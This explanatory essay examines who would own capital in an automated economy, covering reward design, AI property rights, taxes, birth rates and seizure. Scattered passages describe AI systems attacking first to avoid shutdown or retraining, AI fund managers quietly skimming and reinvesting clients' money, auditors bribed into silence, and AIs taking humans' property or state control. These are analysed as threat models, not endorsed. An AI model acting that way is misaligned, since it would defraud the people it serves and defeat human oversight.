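Developers can directly influence how patient an AI is, whereas human patience varies for reasons that nobody controls. They often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises a task and a program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The developer decides how much later rewards count. If each step of delay lowers a reward's value by 1%, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and if each step lowers it by 0.1%, about 90% as much. However, an agent that learns patience in tasks lasting a few hours may not be patient over decades.

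Developers can also influence an agent's attitude to risk, perhaps without realising it. Take the earlier bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and otherwise loses it. Suppose an agent practises ten rounds at a time and its reward is the number of dollars it ends with. Staking everything each round leaves it with 6.2 times its starting money on average, while following the Kelly rule leaves it with 1.5 times. Training will therefore favour staking everything, although that leads to ruin in more than 99% of practice runs. If the reward is the logarithm of the final amount, training will favour the Kelly rule instead.

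So an AI trained only to make as many dollars as possible could be too reckless to accumulate wealth over the long run. A developer could make it less reckless by calculating the reward differently. Training can also change the preferences of an existing model. Mazeika and colleagues trained one to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations that hadn't come up in training.

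Developers' choices may depend on how they earn money. A company that takes a commission on purchases gains when its AI encourages people to spend, while one that charges a percentage of the assets it manages gains when its AI encourages them to save.

A less popular AI could end up managing most of the wealth if it spends less of its users' money. Suppose everyone starts with the same amount and earns 5% a year. Nine-tenths of people use an assistant that spends 4% of their wealth each year, and the rest use one that spends 2%. After about 110 years, the second group owns half of all wealth, although the first assistant still has nine times as many users. The second group could become the richest people in the world even if neither they nor their assistant valued wealth for its own sake.

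## Would the capital belong to humans or to AI systems?

The thriftier assistant managed its users' money but owned none of it, so the users were the ones who grew rich. If AI systems could keep some of what they earned, they might end up with the fortunes instead.

### What the law allows

American law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Suppose an AI agent designs a kitchen for a customer. If the customer refuses to pay, the agent can't sue, because it can't make an enforceable contract. If the customer pays, the agent's owner can take the money and delete the agent if it resists.

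Several states have tried to keep this from changing. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, these laws stop government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person.

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) lists similar bills pending in five more states at the end of June. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March. However, most of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled that session (Eger, 2026, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*). A Kentucky legislator announced another bill in September (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

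Some of the bills mention property directly. Ohio's would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Missouri's would do much the same.

The bills' sponsors don't seem to have been thinking about AI systems becoming wealthy. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. Washington's bill was a response to a local vote that gave legal rights to a river, and it covers AI along with weather and astronomical objects.

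An AI can still control money that it doesn't own. A company's directors can follow an AI's advice on every decision, and a bank that acts as trustee can let an AI choose the investments. An AI needs even less human help to control cryptocurrency, because a program that has a wallet's secret key can send the coins. But the directors can stop following the AI's advice at any time, a court can replace the trustee, and the AI can't sue if someone copies the key and empties the wallet. A ban on AI directors would do little to prevent this kind of control, since human directors could still follow an AI's advice.

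### The case for letting AIs own property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think advanced AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who damage them, as companies can, mainly because they think this would make humans safer. They expect such AIs to have goals that differ from ours, which would give owners a reason to shut them down or retrain them. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, and so would humans who foresaw the attack.

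In one illustration, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because the winner of a war could ignore any court that tried to enforce it.

But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, then make many more such deals. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades, which is more than either would gain from a successful attack. AIs would need property rights as well as contracts, since otherwise their owners could seize whatever they earned.

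The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the trades come quickly enough. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each side needs more than 50 trades a year for peace to be worth more than 5,000. With fewer, even an endless series of trades is worth less than attacking. Peace is therefore easiest to keep with patient AIs. Even then, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking.

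Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* adds the economic argument that workers who can't keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and that wages can't guide them to the jobs where they are most useful. The essay cites research finding that the abolition of serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. The argument depends on the essay's assumption that AIs will have goals of their own, as serfs did, because an AI that wanted nothing for itself wouldn't work harder for pay.

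The essay accepts that humans would have to share the proceeds. If AIs took half of all resources, humans would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. If property rights for AIs made the economy grow 2 percentage points a year faster, that would take about 35 years.

### The case against

AIs that save more than humans would keep increasing their share past half. Suppose again that property rights for AIs add 2 points to growth. If the human share of the economy falls by 1% a year, human income still grows about 1 point a year faster than it would without those rights. If the share falls by 3% a year, human income grows about 1 point slower. So the growth argument works in the long run only if the rights raise annual growth by more than the human share falls each year.

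Zvi sees a dilemma in whether to let AIs own capital. If they can own it, he expects them to end up with all of it, because an AI told to maximise returns will earn the best ones. If they can't own anything, he thinks they will find it hard to do business at all. The second claim is weaker, since an AI can do business in its owner's name, as an employee does.

In *ai rights for human safety*, an online discussion of Salib and Goldstein's article, a reader asks whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cites the article's analysis of trade, in which an AI that is better than people at every task may still hire them because its time is more valuable elsewhere. For example, it might pay humans to maintain its servers while it does research.

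This is a reason to expect humans to have an income, but not to expect them to own much. In the earlier example of three households, the most patient one acquired all the capital, and the other two went on earning wages forever. Salib and Goldstein also accept that the gains from trade could disappear, for instance if AIs were short of the energy that people need to stay alive.

One proposal is to attach duties to AIs' contract and property rights. Courts might enforce an AI's contracts and protect its property only as long as it didn't use its wealth to become more able to harm people. That could stop an AI from buying weapons. But an AI that bought only data centres might obey the rule and still come to own most of the world's capital.

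The state legislators' worry about blame also applies. If an AI that owns $1,000 causes $1 million of damage and the law holds only the AI responsible, the victim gets at most $1,000. A company could take advantage of this by giving its riskiest work to the AIs with the least money.

### Two forecasts

Trammell and Patel expect humans to keep owning the capital while AIs invest it for them, and they expect everyone who pays the same to get equally good advice. Some investors may do better at first because they know things that others don't, but Trammell and Patel think this advantage will fade as the knowledge becomes outdated.

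Large fortunes would still have an advantage. If the best advice costs $10 million a year, that is 0.01% of a $100 billion fortune but 10% of a $100 million one. Inheritance would also become more important. Today each generation builds up capital by saving from its wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents had and how much of it they passed on. Most capital would then belong to the heirs of today's rich, and mainly to the most patient of them.

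The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that AIs would probably own the capital instead. He expects the "human share of capital going to roughly 0", based on an argument by the blogger Beren in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*.

Beren starts with the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution it owned most of the capital and controlled politics, so it seemed perfectly placed to own the factories too. Within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force, even in countries where nobody took its land by force. Beren thinks humans could lose their position to AIs for similar reasons:

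- **The valuable kind of capital changes.** Land gave way to factories and railways, and today's shares and houses may give way to things that nobody yet knows how to invest in.
- **Nobody can buy a piece of everything.** The fastest growth happens in new firms, many of which need little outside money and so have few shares to sell.
- **Owners can't charge each user the most they would pay.** If a human rents out a data centre for $100 and an AI earns $130 by using it, the AI keeps $30. Landlords knew what a field would yield, but they couldn't tell what a factory would earn.
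- **Managers know more than owners.** Shareholders can stop the worst abuses, but they rarely understand a company well enough to run it.

One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this average counts only the families that kept their wealth. Both could be right, since a family can stay rich while its share of national wealth shrinks. Beren thinks that most humans might live far better than today while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

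A bigger problem with the comparison to aristocrats is that, under present law, a human can own the AI that starts a company, so the AI's profit belongs to its owner. An aristocrat couldn't own the industrialist who rented his land, so the industrialist kept the profit. Beren is describing independent AIs, and his argument applies fully only if the law lets AIs own property or if they find ways to keep money without legal ownership.

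The essay by Trammell and Patel also has a gap, because equally good advice puts investors on an equal footing but doesn't guarantee that the adviser is loyal. If every AI manager kept the same fraction of its client's money for itself, inequality among humans wouldn't change, but humans as a group would own less and less.

### A leak of 1% a year

Suppose humans own everything at first, and AI managers keep 1% of human wealth each year and reinvest it. Suppose also that both sides earn the same return and nobody spends anything. The human share then halves in about 69 years and falls to about 5% after 300 years.

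A leak of this size could come from new companies. If firms founded in the past decade make up half of all corporate value, and independent AI founders keep a fifth of each firm, then a tenth of corporate wealth passes to AIs every decade, or about 1% a year.

Human fund managers have charged fees this high without coming to control most resources, because they spend much of what they earn and leave the rest to other humans when they die. An AI that reinvested its fees and never died could keep accumulating wealth.

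The leak shrinks the human share of wealth faster if humans also spend. If they spend 2% of their wealth a year while the AIs spend nothing, the human share halves in about 46 years and falls to 5% after about 135.

Beren claims that keeping control of a growing economy is mathematically almost impossible unless the original owners capture 100% of the new value. His example uses a leak of 1% per "round" (an economic generation rather than a year), but he thinks the true figure is probably over 50%. At 50% per round, the original owners would have about 3% after five rounds.

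But this result depends on nothing ever flowing back. AIs might pay rent to human landowners or hire human workers, and auditors might recover some of the money that managers had taken. If 1% of human wealth passes to AIs each year and some of the AIs' wealth passes back, the human share settles at a level above zero:

| Share of AI wealth that returns to humans each year | Human share in the long run |
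|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 4% | 80% |

These figures assume that humans reinvest what comes back. Kulveit's forecast of roughly zero therefore holds only if the leak continues for centuries and the return flow is very small compared with it. Trammell and Patel's forecast requires the opposite.

### What would stop the leak?

Owners could compare managers and move their money to whichever produced the best results. This competition works well against visible fees but less well against hidden losses, because luck also affects investment results. If two managers' returns typically differ by 5 percentage points a year through luck alone, an owner needs about a century of results to be reasonably sure that one of them is keeping an extra 1%.

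So owners would also have to check what managers did with the money. Humans might not be able to follow the accounts of a fund that made millions of trades a day, but they could employ other AIs as auditors. This would work as long as the auditors didn't cooperate with the managers. An auditor that received a tenth of any missing money it found would have a reason to report it, unless the manager paid it more to stay quiet.

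The most complete remedy would be AI managers that really wanted their owners to prosper. One reader of Beren's post argued that humans with such AIs would probably keep most of the capital, even if other AIs were free to compete with them. These humans would be like an aristocratic family that owned 10% of the land and also had the devoted service of 10% of all industrialists and workers. Christiano made a similar argument about machines that share their owner's values.

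Beren proposes preventing the leak by never creating AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human oversight. He thinks companies have little direct reason to build such agents, since controllable ones are more useful. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an agent able to pursue long-term goals would be worth more, just as an employee with that ability is. If the reader is right, companies will most want to build the AIs that are best at accumulating wealth.

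### Competing for food and electricity

According to an article from the Darden School of Business, the economist Anton Korinek treats both humans and intelligent machines as entities that pursue goals, supply labour and use up scarce resources, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves. This framework doesn't depend on who owns what. A machine can use resources without owning any, just as a racehorse eats hay that belongs to someone else.

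Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider two ways ordinary people could lose this competition. In one, the richest humans use technology to make themselves superhumanly intelligent. In the other, autonomous machines form an economy that doesn't need humans. In both cases, the more productive group gains a growing share of scarce resources, and most people's incomes fall below what they need to survive.

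This result depends heavily on ownership. Suppose a field grows food worth $5,000 a year, and a company will pay $50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for its machines. A tenant farmer would lose his living, but a farmer who owns the field could rent it to the company and, if food prices haven't risen, buy ten times as much food as the field used to grow. People who own land or power stations could therefore gain from competition from machines, at least at first.

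The leak becomes much more dangerous when resources stop growing. If capital earns 5% a year and humans spend nothing but lose 1% of their capital a year, after 300 years they own only 5% of the total but are more than 100,000 times as rich as when they started. But if land and energy are already in full use, a smaller share means less of both. Suppose that humans begin with all of these resources, need a tenth of them to survive and have no other income. Losing 1% a year would leave them with only that tenth after about 230 years.

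Even if humans owned the capital, a small group of them could own nearly everything, both in the scenario with enhanced humans and in Trammell and Patel's forecast. People who had no capital and couldn't earn a wage would then depend on tax-funded support or charity, much as they would if the owners were AIs.

### Whose wishes would an AI trustee carry out?

It is sometimes hard to say whether a human or an AI controls the capital. Suppose a founder leaves $1 billion in a trust whose investments an AI manages. The trust must reinvest everything and pay her descendants nothing until it owns 1% of the world's wealth. After she dies, the trust behaves like an intrinsic accumulator, even though her heirs want to spend the money, the AI has no wishes of its own, and she was the only person involved who may have valued wealth for its own sake.

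One way to tell whose preference governs the money is to ask whose wishes could have changed what happens to it. The AI would have paid for hospitals if the founder had preferred them, but it won't switch to hospitals if her heirs want them. The founder's preference therefore governs the money, even though she is dead. An owner who is merely absent has more control, because he can come back and give new instructions.

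The AI's own judgement matters more as the instructions get older. Suppose machines that own themselves eventually control most of the solar system. If the AI counts them as part of the world's wealth, the trust may never reach 1% and the heirs may never receive anything. If it leaves them out, the trust may have to pay next year. The founder didn't say which she meant, so the AI has to interpret her words. The company that trains the AI could influence that interpretation without handling the money.

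Founders of family fortunes have long looked for ways to bind their heirs. One was the fee tail, which passed land down a family line and stopped each heir from selling it. Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished it one to two centuries ago. AIs could serve the same purpose, since they may be better than people at keeping commitments.

Suppose each generation of heirs has a 20% chance of persuading a human trustee to release the money. The fund would then have about a 17% chance of lasting eight generations, or roughly 240 years. If an AI reduced that risk to 1% per generation, the fund would have about a 92% chance of lasting that long. This could remove one of the main obstacles to the selection argument, which may depend on fortunes surviving for centuries.

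However, an AI can bind the heirs only if they cannot replace or retrain it. Under present law the legal trustee must be a person or an institution such as a bank, and a court can order either to use a different AI. A founder who got around this would also remove the usual protection against a dishonest manager, the owner's power to dismiss them. If an AI that nobody could dismiss kept 1% of the fund for itself each year and reinvested it, it would have about 95% of the money after 300 years.

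## Could birth rates, taxes or force outweigh saving?

An AI trustee might protect a fortune from spendthrift heirs for centuries. During that time, other families could have many more children, a government could tax the fortune, or an army could seize it.

In the June conversation with Patel, Imas argued that evolution might strengthen people's preference for human company. Some people may be happy to let an AI stand in for friends and partners, but those who feel that this would be wrong are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future, and Imas agreed.

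This kind of selection would probably be slow. If people who prefer human company had 10% more children than others in each 30-year generation, and always passed the preference on, their share of the population would take about 690 years to rise from half to nine-tenths.

Religious groups can grow much faster. In *Shall the religious inherit the Earth*, Kaufmann (2010) argued that the most religious people have the largest families and will eventually outnumber everyone else. Israel's ultra-Orthodox population grows by about 4% a year, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* (2022). The institute expects almost one in four Israelis to be ultra-Orthodox by 2050, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*.

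Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that North America has 421,200 Amish, 32% more than in 2017. That is about 3% growth a year, though growth in the latest year was 2.5%. If the Amish kept growing 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else in the United States and Canada, they would make up half of the population in about 230 years. Accumulators who start with 1% of all wealth would also own half of it in about 230 years if their wealth grew 2 points a year faster than everyone else's.

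Growth like this depends on children staying in the group. Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. With five children, that makes at least 4.25 new members per couple. If only 40% joined, each couple would add just two members, and growth would stop. Religious Americans have long had more children than other Americans, but the share with no religion has still risen because so many people leave religion.

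### More heirs, the same fortune

Trammell and Patel disagree with Kaufmann about who would inherit an automated earth, because having more heirs doesn't give a family more capital. Suppose two families each have $1 million, which grows at 3% a year after spending. Every heir has one child in the first family and four in the second. Ignoring spouses' wealth, each family has about $14.3 million after three generations, or 90 years, but the first has one heir and the second has 64.

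If capital earns 5%, each family receives about $715,000 a year from it. Any difference in their incomes comes from wages:

| Wage per person | Small family's income | Large family's income | Large family's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $765,000 | $3.9 million | 84% |
| $5,000 | $720,000 | $1.0 million | 59% |
| Nothing | $715,000 | $715,000 | 50% |

While wages are high, the large family can also save some of them and build up more capital. Without wages, its 64 heirs would each have about $11,000 a year from their capital. If each spent $20,000, they would spend almost $1.3 million a year, far more than their capital earned, and the family's fortune would shrink.

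In reply to Imas, Trammell pointed again to the heavy savers who never run out of uses for capital, and said that some of them, such as Musk, also have many children. Having few children might not matter much for the others if they can live forever, since they wouldn't need heirs to keep their fortunes going.

An AI can invest by copying itself, as the agent that spent its profit on more computers did. A child costs its parents money for many years, but a copy of an AI can start earning at once if it has a computer to run on. If an AI runs 100 copies on computers that used to run ten, each copy gets a tenth as much computing power as before, much as each of the 64 heirs gets a small part of the family fortune. The self-copying probes that Patel described are an extreme case of copying as investment, in which the probes that reproduced fastest would also be the ones that saved the most.

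### Why a cap on inequality would favour large families

Large families could regain their advantage if governments limited inequality. Suppose the law caps each person's income at ten times the median. Once a founder reaches the cap, he can't get any further ahead by saving, but his family can still gain by having more members. A family with 64 heirs could receive up to 640 times the median income, compared with ten times for a family with one heir.

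Trammell and Patel think that under a permanent limit on inequality, groups that have more children would come to control most resources more easily than they could today. Parents who have more children now leave a smaller inheritance to each and can spend less on each child's education, which lowers the child's wages. The limit would remove much of this disadvantage.

The result would be very different if AIs counted as people. If everyone were entitled to $10,000 a year, an AI that made a million copies of itself could claim $10 billion. A government that wanted to share wealth equally would first have to decide which copies, if any, should get a share.

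### Taxes aimed at accumulators

Trammell and Patel's main proposal is a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would discourage saving, and that this would slow growth more than it would today because saving would drive growth in an automated economy. But they see little alternative for anyone who wants to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

A tax stops accumulators from gaining on everyone else only if it offsets the whole gap in growth rates. If their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other people's, an annual tax of 2% on their wealth alone would roughly hold their share steady. If automation widened the gap to 10 points, they would still come to own half of all wealth under the same tax, but in year 57 instead of year 46. A flat tax on everyone's capital would leave the gap unchanged.

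Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones. People care less about what their heirs receive than about what they will spend themselves, and they leave about half of their bequests only because they died before using the money. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than a tax on living owners. But the tax is collected only when owners die. Michau and colleagues calculate that if capital earns 4%, a 40% inheritance tax every 25 years is roughly equivalent to an annual wealth tax of 2.1%. If owners lived for 200 years, the same inheritance tax would reduce a fortune's growth by only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. Zvi doubts that very rich people, or AIs, would die at all in such a world.

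A third possibility is a minimum spending rate for individuals, similar to the one for American foundations. If people had to spend at least 3% of their wealth each year and the state confiscated any shortfall, nobody could gain an advantage by spending only 1%. This proposal targets accumulators most directly, but someone would have to define spending. Trammell and Patel recognise that people might "spend" the money on research, which is closer to investment. An AI could likewise describe a new data centre as consumption. Zvi expects the rule to cause enormous waste, because owners would have to use up resources they didn't want to use.

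A progressive tax on consumption would be easier to define, but an intrinsic accumulator could pay almost none of it while coming to own most of the world. Trammell and Patel say that it would be roughly equivalent to taxing income from capital, because "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". This isn't true of an intrinsic accumulator, who may never intend to consume the money. In a note added in January 2026, they acknowledge that ownership could become completely concentrated even if the government taxed all consumption at the same rate and divided the proceeds equally.

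In June Trammell suggested that a government could use the revenue from a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy shares and give them to everyone. Imas preferred giving people capital over regular payments, because he worried that payments would leave people dependent on whoever was in power. But many recipients would eventually sell their shares to spend the money, and accumulators would be the natural buyers. Trammell and Patel therefore also consider a maximum spending rate, to keep people from using up assets that they and their heirs will need.

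Simply keeping people out of poverty would take much lower taxes. If automation made the economy 100 times as large, 1% of its output would equal everything the world produces today. Zvi thinks this would be enough, and that he could happily live with other people owning galaxies. He takes more seriously the worry that the owners would use their wealth to gain power, which a 1% tax would do little to prevent.

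### Could capital escape the tax?

Owners can move their money to another country more easily than workers can move their families, and they often don't need to move any machines to do it. Suppose, as Trammell and Patel do, that an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. She leaves her machines where they are but invests all her profits in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much there as in the country that raised taxes after a little over eight years. If it earns 100%, this takes about seven months.

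She can move even faster if machines go out of date quickly. If computer chips lose 30% of their value each year and she stops replacing them in the high-tax country, half of her capital there will be gone in about two years. In an automated economy she could also build in places with few workers, or in international waters or space, where there may be no country able to tax her.

Rich countries can pressure tax havens today. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Small havens have small economies partly because they have few workers, but with robots their economies could grow as fast as investors sent them capital. If a haven started with 1% of the world's capital and its capital grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everywhere else's, it would have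 half the world's capital after 46 years and might by then be too powerful to threaten.

Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective tax would need strong international coordination. They hope AI could help countries monitor each other and keep their promises, but they don't sound confident. Zvi thinks they exaggerate the difficulty, because governments already know how to restrict capital movements and powerful countries can impose their wishes on weak ones. He thinks the main problem is getting whoever holds power to want the tax. He agrees that collecting it from the owner of a distant galaxy would be harder.

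Land can't move, so a government could tax it without driving it abroad. But too little of global income comes from natural resources for such a tax to raise much today. It would become more useful if land and energy ran short and accumulators bought them up, since it would then apply to fortunes that had escaped other taxes.

### What happened when economists simulated the taxes?

Michau and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which a fifth of households value wealth for its own sake. They used it to simulate an annual tax of 2% on wealth above $10 million, and a tax of 50% on consumption above $200,000 a year. In both cases the government gave the proceeds to households with little or no wealth.

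| | Tax on wealth | Tax on consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Households that pay it at first | 0.23% | 0.25% |
| First annual payment to a household with no wealth | $2,216 | $426 |
| Wealth inequality | Narrows sharply | Hardly changes |
| Capital stock | Falls by up to 3.1% | Rises slightly |
| Effect on the poorest households' consumption | Positive at first, negative after about 39 years | Positive throughout |

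Over a century, the wealth tax reduced the average wealth of the richest 1% by 61%, as rich households saved less. The next richest 9% gained most, with their average wealth rising 47%, because capital became scarcer and earned a higher return. As the largest fortunes shrank, so did the revenue from taxing them and the payments to poor households, but poor households' wages remained lower because the economy had fewer machines.

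Much of this happens because rich and poor people use an extra dollar differently. Suppose a rich woman earns 4% on her capital and saves three-quarters of her income. If the government takes a dollar from her, she cuts her spending by only about one cent a year. A poor family that receives the dollar soon spends most of it. Total consumption rises, so less is left for building machines.

The consumption tax mainly affected rich families that had lost their love of wealth and were spending what their ancestors had saved. Families that still loved wealth spent relatively little, so they paid little tax and kept accumulating. The tax therefore helped poor people but did little to change who owned the economy. Michau and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might also weaken the love of wealth, if people enjoy a fortune less knowing that spending it would be taxed, but they leave that possibility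 for later research.

The consumption tax does more for poor people's living standards in the long run, while the wealth tax does more to stop a few owners from deciding what the economy produces, so the choice depends on which matters more to people. But both simulations assume that production needs workers, so their results may not hold under full automation. For example, if wages were already close to zero, a smaller capital stock could hardly lower them.

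Under full automation, the main drawback of a wealth tax would be slower growth. Suppose robots can build more robots at a constant return, and the government spends all the revenue on consumption. A 4% tax on wealth would at first raise twice as much as a 2% tax, but the taxed fortunes would grow about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. After about 35 years, the 2% tax would raise more each year.

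### Who would really pay?

Workers may end up bearing the cost of a tax that a government collects from the owners of capital. Albrecht argues that this is likely under Trammell and Patel's own assumptions. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they will stop adding capital until the pre-tax return has risen enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

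Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, machines don't wear out, and savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes 20% of the income from capital, machines have to earn 5% before tax. The capital stock shrinks until they do, by about 31%. Output falls to 86 and wages to about 52. The tax raises about 7, so even if workers receive all of it, they have about 59, less than the 60 they started with.

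Albrecht adds that workers would lose more if machines could replace them more easily, because firms would then cut back further on capital when it became expensive. He sees a contradiction in Trammell and Patel's position, which requires capital to grow readily for inequality to rise sharply, but not to shrink when the government taxes it. International coordination would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from spending the money instead of saving it.

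His argument against taxing capital is strongest before full automation, when most people still depend on wages, and weaker once wages hardly matter. It also doesn't show that the tax would fail to limit large fortunes. In the example, owners end up with 31% less capital. People who mainly want to prevent a few accumulators from owning everything might consider that a success despite the expense.

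Accumulators may also be easier to tax than other savers, because it takes a heavier tax to stop them accumulating. In the simplest model of people who love wealth, an ordinary saver with a discount rate of 3% starts to run down their fortune when capital earns less than 3% after tax. An equally impatient saver who loves wealth, with a γ of 2, doesn't do so until the after-tax return falls below 1%. If capital earned 5% and the government took 2 points from both, the ordinary saver's fortune would stop growing, while the wealth-lover's would still grow by 2% a year. The rich households that Michau and colleagues simulated were less persistent, though, and responded to the wealth tax by spending more.

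Albrecht also mentions the economist Basil Halperin's reply that when wages disappear, governments could tax consumption or land as well as capital. Taxing land avoids Albrecht's objection, because nobody can respond by producing less land.

### Would the owners keep what they own?

The reasoning about all these taxes holds only if a government can make the owners of capital obey it and the owners can keep whatever it leaves them. Zvi thinks it would be unwise to expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of AIs far more capable than people. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such rights to writing a claim of ownership on a card and waving it at the sea.

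Zvi worries more specifically that AIs might take humans' property while still respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. For example, English monasteries lost their land under Henry VIII, and many of the land's private buyers kept it securely.

Trammell and Patel think humans could keep democratic control even if nobody needed their labour. Some economists believe democracy spread because industry came to depend on workers who could organise. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power, and that AI might spread this ability more widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce. They hope society could find a much less dangerous way to give everyone enough power to demand a say. They compare this with exercise, which most people used to get at work and now have to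 get elsewhere.

Kulveit, in a comment on the same essay, doubts that this would work. A state depends on people for more than their labour. Officials run it, soldiers and police defend it, voters can dismiss its leaders, and crowds can revolt. Kulveit expects all of this dependence to decline at about the same time as labour's share of income. Biological weapons would be little use against a state that ran on machines, because they mainly harm people. If they did threaten the state, it would have a reason to keep the human population small and under close control.

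Trammell himself suggested in June that human control might not last. He expects that laws reserving jobs such as judge or legislator for people will be temporary. If political systems run by AIs turn out to be much more efficient, he thinks they will probably outcompete the others.

A more hopeful argument is that owners protect each other's property because any of them could be the next victim. Suppose ten groups own equal shares of all wealth, and nine of them could seize the other group's share. Each of the nine would become about 11% richer. But each group would expect to lose more than it gained if the seizure created even a 20% chance that the others would later do the same to it. The groups would have even more reason to hold back if they disliked risk, or if insecure property would discourage investment and trade. This may help explain why modern societies protect people such as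 the Amish, who refuse to fight.

This argument works best when nobody knows who will be weak in future. If AIs were confident they would always be stronger than humans, they could treat humans as a special case without making their own property less secure. The Amish also have sympathetic neighbours and courts that treat them as fellow citizens. AIs might not feel such sympathy, although developers could try to create it.

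Humans could also lose their property without anyone breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a field could grow food worth $5,000 a year or earn $50,000 in rent from a company that wanted it for solar panels. If the government taxed the field at $45,000 a year, its owner would have to stop farming and rent it out, keeping $5,000 after tax. That would be a good way to share the gains from automation if the government returned the money to its citizens. But a government controlled by AIs could charge the same tax and spend the money on more machines.

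Seizure could also slow accumulators down. If each fortune had a 1% chance of being confiscated every year, a single fortune would have about a 10% chance of lasting 230 years. Across many separate fortunes, the losses would reduce combined growth by about 1 percentage point a year. Accumulators who started with 1% of all wealth and a 2-point advantage in annual growth would then need 460 years to own half, compared with 230 without the losses. Protecting a fortune also costs money, so selection might favour owners who were good at both defending and increasing their wealth.

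A very large fortune may be in more danger than a small one because it is easier to notice. Patel similarly thought that having only a few leading AI companies gave the government an obvious target, and he mentioned the threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act lets an American president direct private industry.

### Which would act first?

Of the three, taxes could most easily stop accumulators before compounding makes them dominant. If accumulators start with 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they still own less than 7% after 20 years. With a 2-point gap, reaching that share takes a century. A legislature can pass a tax in a few months, and Parliament restricted trusts like Thellusson's within three years of his death.

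But a legislature is more likely to notice one enormous fortune than thousands of smaller ones that are growing just as fast. It would also have to keep the tax in place. If it repealed a tax that had held accumulators to 7% of all wealth, and they resumed growing 10 points faster than everyone else, they would own half of all wealth 26 years later.

Force could act even sooner, since an army can seize property in a day. A seizure might end the accumulators' advantage, or it might give everything to a new owner even less willing to share. If AIs took control of the state, they could stop humans from taxing AI-owned capital even before it had grown very large. AI managers could do the same more gradually by keeping some of their clients' money and using it to gain political influence.

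Higher birth rates would probably take effect too late to outweigh saving. A group that started as 1% of the population and grew 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else would need about 150 years to become a majority. Even then, its size would bring it wealth only if its members still earned wages or if their votes still decided who paid tax.
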